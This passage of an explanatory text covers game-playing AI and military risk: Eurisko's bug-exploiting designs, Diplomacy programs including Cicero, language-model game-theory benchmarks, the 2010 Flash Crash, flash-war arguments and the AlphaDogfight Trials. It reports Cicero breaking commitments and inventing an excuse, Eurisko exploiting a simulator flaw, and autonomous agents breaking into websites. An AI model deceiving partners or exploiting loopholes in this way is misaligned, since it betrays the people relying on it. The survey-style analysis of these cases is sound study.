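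Another of Eurisko's chip designs was a very small memory cell that turned out to depend on a bug. The software was meant to check each region's neighbours on a grid, but it had lost the test for the grid's edges, so it treated regions on the right-hand edge as neighbours of those on the left. The design could work only if somebody gave the chip a half-twist and joined its ends to make a Möbius strip. The mistake did little harm because people found it while the design was still on paper. People who write wargames could use the same kind of search to find loopholes in their own games before anybody draws military conclusions from the results.

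But inspectors can reject good ideas as well as bad ones. Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleet in 1981 because it had almost no large weapons, and at its next fleet because it also had no armour. Had those players been the reviewers, neither fleet would have entered the tournament. Inspection also works better for a design or a written plan, which stays the same while people study it, than for a program that keeps choosing new actions during a fight and may first use a loophole then.

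Reviewers therefore need to test designs outside the simulator, as engineers did with the chip by making it. A navy can't stage a war to try out a fleet, but it can separately test many of the assumptions behind the fleet's design, such as how long damaged ships take to trade places with those in the rear, or whether a small, fast boat is as hard to hit as the simulator assumes.

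## Diplomacy: playing when rivals can also gain together

Unlike nearly all the games discussed so far, Diplomacy gives every player reasons to help an opponent. It is a board game set in Europe before the First World War, and each of its seven players runs one of the great powers. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Before each turn the players talk in private, two at a time. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

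Much of the negotiation is about support. A unit can attack a neighbouring province, defend the one it occupies, or support another unit's attack or defence, even if that unit belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support, and a player with no allies rarely makes much progress.

If nobody reaches 18 centres and the survivors agree to a draw, a common rule gives player *i*, who holds *C*ᵢ centres, the score

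$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Suppose six players hold 5 centres each and the seventh holds 4. Each of the six scores about 15 per cent. If two of them divide a neighbour's 5 centres and end up with 8 and 7, their scores rise to 31 and 24 per cent, while the others with 5 centres drop to 12. The seven scores always add up to 100 per cent, so the players can't gain as a group, but any two can gain together at the expense of the rest, which makes the dealings between those two a general-sum game.

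### Choosing a side of the road

Two drivers approach each other on a road in a country without traffic laws. Each must keep to the left or to the right:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Driver keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

The drivers are in a Nash equilibrium if they both keep left or both keep right. In the stag hunt, the hunters could see that one equilibrium was better for both of them. Here the two are equally good, so a driver can't calculate which one to expect, and if one expects left and the other right, they crash. This is the equilibrium selection problem. People solve it with conventions, which newcomers learn by watching others.

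A program that learns to drive by self-play practises only with copies of itself. The copies settle on one side of the road, perhaps by chance early in training, and then never crash in tests against each other. But the program crashes every time among people who drive on the other side, and more self-play won't help. If a game contains ten such two-way choices and self-play settles each at random, the chance of matching the human convention on all ten is 1 in 1,024.

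Diplomacy is full of these choices. Two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and the support does nothing unless it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, which bans talking, they have to work this out from each other's moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this version purely by self-play. In a two-player variant, which leaves nobody to ally with, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players after a correction for luck. (It was still exploitable, like KataGo. An opponent trained against a fixed copy won between 86 and 91 per cent of its games, depending on DORA's settings.)

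In the seven-player game, the researchers played one agent against six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-started" agent used much the same self-play method as DORA but began from networks trained on human games.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
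| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs are the best evidence that conventions are the cause. The runs differed only in their random starting points, yet each produced a player that did badly among copies of the other. If one player had simply been stronger, it should have done well there.

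### Staying close to human play

The remedy is to penalise a program for straying from what people would probably do. DeepNash's training used a penalty of the same form, but its reference strategy kept moving, because any equilibrium is good enough in Stratego. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the reference fixed on a network trained to predict human moves. Player *i* then maximises

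$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary expected payoff, which depends on the player's strategy πᵢ and everyone else's. τᵢ(*a*) is the predicted probability that a person would choose action *a*. The sum is zero if the program plays exactly as predicted, and it grows as the program shifts probability towards actions people rarely choose. λ sets how heavily the program is penalised for this.

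If the value *Q*(*a*) of each action is known, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(*a*)e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ). Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once, but B is worth 0.1 more:

| λ | How often the program plays B |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

A large penalty makes the program imitate people, including their mistakes, while a small one lets it play for the highest payoff and follow the human reference mainly when the options are about equally good. A small penalty can be enough for choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the payoffs don't favour either side and a prediction of how people drive can decide the choice.

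A mild penalty didn't weaken play in Jacob and colleagues' tests on no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, their program predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than planning without a penalty.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds the penalty into self-play. Its program, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have a range of values of λ and plays with a low one itself, so it expects people to be fairly conventional and leaves itself more freedom. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 per cent and came first and third in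 the ratings. DORA averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd out of 43, so self-play alone had produced a middling player against people.

The margins of error for Diplodocus were about 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that it is better than the best humans. They asked three expert players to review the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and chose one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

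### How Cicero negotiated

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played the full game, including negotiating with other players. Noam Brown, who had built Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, and David Wu, who developed KataGo, worked on Cicero, as they had on DORA and Diplodocus. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero learned from 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included the players' messages.

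Cicero began each round of planning with a network trained on human games, which predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation. It used these estimates as the reference in the penalty formula, so its final predictions also took account of what would benefit each player. It did not separately judge whether a message was a lie. If a player promised to retreat but had much to gain by attacking, Cicero raised its estimate of the chance of an attack.

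In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England, which it is fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will retreat, and withdraws its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps fighting. If England agrees on condition that Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

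It then chose its own orders by looking for the best reply to the predicted moves, with a small penalty for departing from what people would expect from the conversation. The weight on this penalty, λ, was 0.003, lower than the values it used to predict the other players' moves.

To write a message, Cicero gave its language model an "intent", which consisted of its own planned orders and the orders it was trying to get the recipient to give. It chose the recipient's orders by picking the ones that were best for Cicero from those it rated as reasonably likely. If it planned to move into Bulgaria with Italy's help, for example, it might ask Italy to support the move. The model had learned to do this from human messages, each labelled automatically with the moves the two players would most likely have made if the conversation had ended there. Experts judged 93 per cent of the resulting messages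 consistent with the plan, compared with 76 per cent for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

Finally, filters checked each message. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and caught 83 per cent of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that didn't fit the intent, and another removed those that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for instance by telling a neighbour about a planned attack. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

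Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, which put it in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. The fairest comparison is with an equal share among seven players, which is 14.3 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Cicero scored more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent, but that average is just the remaining 74.2 per cent divided by six. No player's messages during the games showed any suspicion that Cicero was a program. The players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped to hide its mistakes.

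### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They had reason to say so, because Cicero based its messages on the orders it was then planning to give.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Park and colleagues, disputes the claim with examples from Cicero's games. As France, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. It won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The human playing Russia asked why and told Cicero that it was now obviously a threat to everyone. In another game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and it explained its absence with an invented story about a girlfriend.

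Much of this is compatible with how Bakhtin and colleagues say Cicero worked. It could send a message that matched its plan and then change the plan a minute later. Its intents for later turns came from a network that imitates people, so a promise about next year didn't depend on any plan of Cicero's own. The girlfriend had nothing to do with orders, so tying messages to a plan couldn't stop Cicero from inventing her. The commitment by France is a more serious charge, because the intents and filters were supposed to prevent promises that contradicted the current plan. They didn't always succeed, and in a test the filter for such contradictions caught only 65 per cent of them. Settling the French case would require knowing Cicero's intent when it sent the message, which the conversation alone doesn't show.

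The claim that Cicero was honest therefore holds best for what it planned when it spoke, and doesn't mean that it kept its word. An ally who loses a province has little reason to care whether Cicero never planned to keep its promise or changed its plan afterwards.

Cicero wasn't especially good at deception, however. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play, and analysed the messages separately from the tactics. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans on the board but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them, so its success seems to have come mostly from its moves. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, since a program can deceive people often without being good at it.

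### Language models without special training

Later work used much simpler systems. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiations, without any training on it. The larger models did best, but the smaller ones still played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) instead trained a language model for the version without negotiation. The model averaged 23 per cent in games where copies of a rival program held the other six powers. The rivals included Cicero, but without the planning that had made it strong in the league.

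One game of Diplomacy takes hours and depends a good deal on chance, so researchers also use games that are simpler to interpret. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected almost 32,000 decisions by language models, each with a written reason. They used the usual payoffs, with 3 points each if both players cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 5 for a lone defector, whose opponent got 0. A typical tournament began with two copies of each of ten classic strategies and two language models, making 24 players. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies at the expense of those that didn't.

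They varied the probability *p* that a match ended after each round. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, steady cooperation earns 3/*p* on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 once and then 1 a round, which comes to 4 + 1/*p*. Cooperation is therefore better only if *p* is below one half:

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
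| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

The models nearly always survived, but their styles differed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was ruinous. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation and still did better than OpenAI's model head to head. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the four main tournaments only once and used small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so these styles may not carry over to newer systems from the same companies.

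One of the published rationales shows how a player can miss a joint gain. In a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending each round, Gemini's stated reason for defecting was that its opponent had cooperated once and defected twice, and would probably defect again. The opponent was playing a forgiving form of tit for tat, which opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection. Gemini must therefore have defected first, and was now treating the retaliation as a reason to continue. Assuming Gemini had also defected in the previous round, returning to cooperation would have earned it about 9.3 points over the rest of the match, compared with 5.6 for defecting throughout.

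### GT-HarmBench

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts similar choices into realistic stories, based on a public catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. GPT-5.1 matched the risks to six simple games, wrote the scenarios and discarded the poor ones, leaving 1,535. In one, structured as a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

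Each of 15 models answered for both sides, without any communication between them. In the current version of the study, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases:

| Game | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| Simple coordination, like the two drivers | 80% |
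| No conflict (included as a check) | 100% |

Results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. More capable models did not reliably do better.

A high score doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Each model plays against itself, so one that always cooperates gets a perfect score in the prisoner's dilemma and is never exploited. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models suffered most of the loss. OpenAI's models had the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

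Adding numerical payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken also cut the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points. When given only the payoffs, without a story, models defected in the prisoner's dilemma about 91 per cent of the time. A military planner who presents a crisis to a model as a table of scores may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same crisis in words.

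Cobben and colleagues then tested remedies on six of the models by adding a paragraph to each story. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side worked best, raising the share of good outcomes from 62 to about 93 per cent. But in the game of chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on. These tests used only written stories, and a real mediator would first have to earn both governments' trust.

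### Zero-sum habits among possible allies

A program built for two-player zero-sum games has good reason to ignore its opponent's offers. Whatever helps the sender must hurt the receiver, so a proposed truce is either a trick or a mistake. The same suspicion works badly for two drivers choosing a side of the road, because both gain by avoiding a crash. A driver who assumes the other wants a crash does best by tossing a coin between left and right, which guarantees an average of −4.5. If the other driver wants to avoid a crash and always keeps left, the suspicious driver still crashes half the time, when keeping left would have earned 1.

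Scoring can create the same problem if a programmer rewards a program for the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation (3 points each) and mutual defection (1 point each) both give a difference of zero, so the program has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation, and defecting can never put it behind. A military program whose score is enemy losses minus its own side's losses has the same flaw. If the two sides are losing the same number of people, a ceasefire that saves thousands on each side doesn't improve its score.

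Cicero decided whether to trust another player by predicting what that player would do after an offer, as in its truce with England. But those predictions depended on records of more than 100,000 games that people had played under the same rules. Governments have been through far fewer serious crises, each with different weapons, leaders and stakes, so a program would have much less evidence about which offers an enemy is likely to honour.

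## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: competing programs at machine speed

On financial exchanges, programs owned by rival firms react to one another within thousandths of a second and exchange only orders to buy and sell, whereas Cicero's opponents had five minutes to talk before each turn. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, such programs helped push US share prices down by several per cent in under five minutes, in what traders call the Flash Crash. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Several writers on autonomous weapons treat the crash as a warning of how a war could start without anyone deciding to start it.

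### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. All E-mini trading is on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago, so investigators could trace every trade to an account. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, less than five months later. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

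At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators didn't name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

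Some of the buyers were investors who meant to keep the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The rest were mostly fast traders, who buy and resell all day and hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, according to the regulators, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

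By then, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The E-mini had lost 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and a large fund that tracks the same index had lost 6 per cent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The mutual fund company's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts.

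At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise. According to CME Group (2010), the pause gave traders time to place the orders that reversed the fall.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and some shares kept falling. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*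 (2010). The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

### The argument over causes

The regulators attributed the crash mainly to the mutual fund company's program. The company, Waddell & Reed, denied that it had meant to disrupt the market, and accounts differed on how forcefully the program had sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers. Other researchers, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available.

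The fast traders' role is also in dispute. In an earlier version of their study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The final version stresses that their trading pattern didn't change when prices fell, although they sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped further shortly before the pause. These findings are compatible, because a trading pattern that is harmless on an ordinary day can do a lot of harm when the market is short of buyers. Agreement between the study and the regulators' report is weaker evidence than it looks, because the report drew partly on a draft of the study and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

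In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini. His program placed large orders to sell a little above the market price, then moved or cancelled them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think many people want to sell. The authorities said he had used the program for more than two hours on the day of the crash, with orders worth as much as $200 million. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

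He admitted spoofing the market, but his plea doesn't show that he caused the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash. His false orders may still have deterred some buyers on an afternoon when the market was short of them.

### Sensible rules that feed on one another

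Each program's rule makes sense on its own. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a seller who keeps to 9 per cent of the volume should not flood the market. A fast trader who holds few contracts can't lose much on them. A firm whose program stops trading when prices move strangely protects itself against bad data.

On 6 May, according to the CFTC and SEC report, the fast traders raised the volume by passing contracts among themselves, and the mutual fund company's program responded by selling faster. The program treated the extra volume as a sign of more buyers, but there were no additional buyers.

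Suppose the program sells 4,500 contracts in one minute, each contract changes hands 12 times, and nobody else trades. The volume is then 54,000, so the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 4,860 contracts, in the next minute. If each of those also changes hands 12 times, the volume rises to 58,320 and the next sale to 5,249. Sales grow by 8 per cent a minute and double in nine minutes. But if each contract changes hands only ten times, sales shrink by 10 per cent a minute. The tipping point is 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. Neither firm could find this tipping point by testing its own program, because it depends on both programs.

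Feedback explains only part of the crash. In the minutes before it, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fast traders and the slower market makers, who also buy and resell through the day, never held more than 6,000 between them. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore attribute the crash mainly to selling that exceeded what such traders were willing to hold. An imbalance of that size would probably have pushed the price down a long way even if none of the programs had reacted to each other. This makes the crash a weaker model for war, where people fear a spiral that starts from almost nothing.

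### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warned of a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). He compared it with the crash, but pointed out that war has no referee who can call a time-out. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer had made a similar argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. In a crisis, two armed forces may station drones and other autonomous weapons close together. Each side's weapons have to react within seconds, or the other side might destroy them first. Each side also keeps its programs secret, so nobody can test how the two will behave together. Altmann and Sauer suggest that one program might mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and fire back, and the other side's program would then respond to a real attack.

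Two programs don't have to be aggressive for this to happen. Suppose side A has 100 drones in the air. Side B's program counts them and launches a number in proportion, and then A's program adjusts its own number in proportion to B's. One exchange consists of a reply from each side:

| B's reply to A | A's reply to B | A's drones after 10 exchanges | After 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 10% more | 673 | 4,526 |
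| 5% fewer | 10% more | 155 | 241 |
| 10% fewer | 10% more | 90 | 82 |

In the second row, B always sends fewer drones than it sees, but the numbers still rise. This happens whenever the product of the two multipliers is more than 1, and here it is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. B's planners could look at their own rule and wrongly conclude that it can't cause an escalation. People have almost three weeks to notice what is happening before the twentieth exchange if each exchange takes a day, but only 20 seconds if each takes a second.

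### How far the comparison holds

Nobody has yet seen a flash war, and there are good reasons to doubt that armed forces would behave like trading programs. Traders meet on the same exchange all day, and more than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini in the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. Opposing armed forces spend most of their time out of each other's range, and they have to move physical things. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, which gives an officer time to make a telephone call. These reasons are weaker for cyber-attacks, for drones a few hundred metres apart, or for a ship's defences against a missile that is already close.

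Commanders also have strong reasons to keep control, since they use force for a purpose, and a war that a program starts by accident is unlikely to serve it. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis. That is probably right, but a flash war requires much less delegation. A captain who lets the ship's defences fire automatically has handed over only one decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington institute, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so that they can act faster than their enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations. But he also said that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting a war are still lacking.

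CSIS also argues that, because wars are rare and reconnaissance flights are common, a program that has learned from past data should treat extra flights as routine. This may well be true of a program that estimates probabilities, but it doesn't apply to one with a fixed trigger, such as "fire if an object approaches faster than a set speed". And a warning system that assigns war a very low probability will sometimes miss a real attack, which gives its owners a reason to make it more sensitive.

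CSIS also complains that writers on flash wars had relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games without testing their claims. It tried to improve on this work by running an experiment.

### Two sets of wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players commanded the forces of either China or the United States and its allies, and could decide how much freedom to give their autonomous systems. They used these settings as signals, for instance to show resolve. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially attempts to de-escalate.

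This was a single exploratory game. No second group played the same crisis with ordinary forces, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the machines. The result also depends on what the organisers assumed the machines would do.

CSIS held two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. Each player advised Green State, a nuclear power whose treaty ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups. Both received the same information, except that one group's intelligence estimate described Purple's AI capabilities and the other's left them unknown. Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent in each of three rounds:

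| Round | Purple's action | Players' task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressure on the ally | Pick three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options |
| 2 | Missile strikes on an airfield and a naval base, which also killed four Green advisers | Pick a military response and a part of Purple's command network to target |
| 3 | Conventional strikes on both countries, including Green's early-warning radars | The same |

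On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Both groups used a similar mix of responses in the first round, at similar average intensity, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in later rounds. They differed in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left a way out, while those who didn't know chose harder conventional strikes. Some of the players who didn't know argued for escalating to end the fighting sooner.

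There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round. Medium-intensity responses made up 60 per cent of choices in the group that didn't know, compared with 36 per cent in the other. The players who didn't know wanted to find out what Purple's systems could do, and CSIS warns that probing a rival to learn this could cause unintended escalation.

With about 15 people in each group, though, a standard test will usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average player and one more aggressive than five out of six others. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and a wider range of players, including more from outside the United States.

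RAND reported unintended escalation, while CSIS concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but the two studies tested different things. In the CSIS games, AI appeared only as a line in an intelligence estimate, and no machine could act while the players were talking. The games tested whether knowing about a rival's AI changes what experienced people recommend. They could not have produced a flash war, so the absence of one doesn't count against Scharre. RAND's game did let machines act first, but it had no control group. A better test would combine CSIS's random assignment with actual programs that respond to each other faster than the players can.

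### Circuit breakers and hotlines

CME Group's pause worked because every E-mini trade had to go through one exchange, which could stop them all at once. The exchange had also set the trigger in advance. If a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, trading stopped without anyone having to work out the cause first.

Even in markets, such brakes often fail. The United States already had circuit breakers to halt the whole stock market, but none was triggered on 6 May, according to the regulators' report as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC and the exchanges responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015 the E-mini fell by 5 per cent before the stock market opened, reached its limit and paused for five minutes. SEC figures show that the fund that tracks the same index still dropped to 7.8 per cent below its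 previous close soon after the opening, before it recovered.

A pause that only some participants observe can make things worse. Firms that switched off their programs on 6 May protected themselves but left the market with fewer buyers. The problem is harsher for a military commander who orders autonomous weapons to hold fire, because the enemy may keep shooting. If both sides would rather stop than win the fight, they are in a stag hunt, where each will stop only if it expects the other to. A stock exchange solves this problem by halting trading for everyone at once. Hostile governments have no such operator, and casualties cannot be reversed the way the exchanges cancelled trades after the crash.

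The nearest military equivalents are agreed rules and channels for communication. China and the United States have rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which officers from both sides reviewed in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month. Such rules can give crews more time by keeping their ships further apart, but they don't stop a weapon that has begun to fire.

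In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. OpenAI had admitted that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. The channel addresses this problem. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what will count as an incident and who will be at each end of the channel.

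Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in early November that the two countries were establishing the channel. At the end of the month, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Even with a working channel, Washington could learn of a safety incident too late to warn Beijing, because no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report such incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. A hotline is also limited by how fast people can respond. It could help in a crisis that builds up over hours or days, but the drones in the first row of the table would go through 20 exchanges before anyone answered the call.

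A promise to keep people in charge of the weapons would come closer to a brake. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. The promise also covers only "major" operations, while a flash war would be most likely to begin with a smaller one, such as a patrol boat automatically shooting down a drone.

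## Air combat: from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

The promise Bessent described is about launching operations. Once a fight has begun, the case for giving a program control is strongest where fractions of a second matter, as in a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. Programs have beaten experienced pilots in simulated dogfights, and since December 2022 they have flown a real fighter in mock combat.

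### A game with known physics

Researchers have studied automatic air combat since the early 1950s, when the mathematician Rufus Isaacs wrote about games of pursuit at RAND. A duel between two aircraft is easier to model as a game than a war is. Engineers know the physics of flight well enough to simulate it accurately, and a computer can run a five-minute fight much faster than real time. A duel also has only two players, and it is usually clear who won.

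The duel is also nearly zero-sum, except that both sides would rather have both aircraft fly home than collide. Scoring only wins, losses and draws gives these two outcomes the same value.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 the US military's research agency, DARPA, chose eight teams to write programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight. The teams included a university institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account.

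APL gave the teams a range of opponents to train against. The simplest flew straight ahead like a cruise missile. The most advanced had learned by self-play against a pool of its own earlier versions, and it faced the stronger ones more often. Each time the newest version won often enough, APL added a copy to the pool.

The final event took place over three days in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company that didn't usually work for the Defense Department, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that Heron attributed its success to using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including control of the aircraft. Heron kept some of its methods secret.

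Heron's program then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The program won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first passed each other. If the two had been equally good, the program would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so Heron's result was probably not luck.

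But the contest favoured the programs. They received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction at every moment, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. APL tried to give the pilot equivalent information through a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read it while flying. One of the losing entrants, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), noted that fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality. Banger did have the advantage of being able to change his tactics between fights, while Heron's program couldn't learn during the match. He survived longer each time but never hit the program's aircraft.

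### Turning hits into a reward

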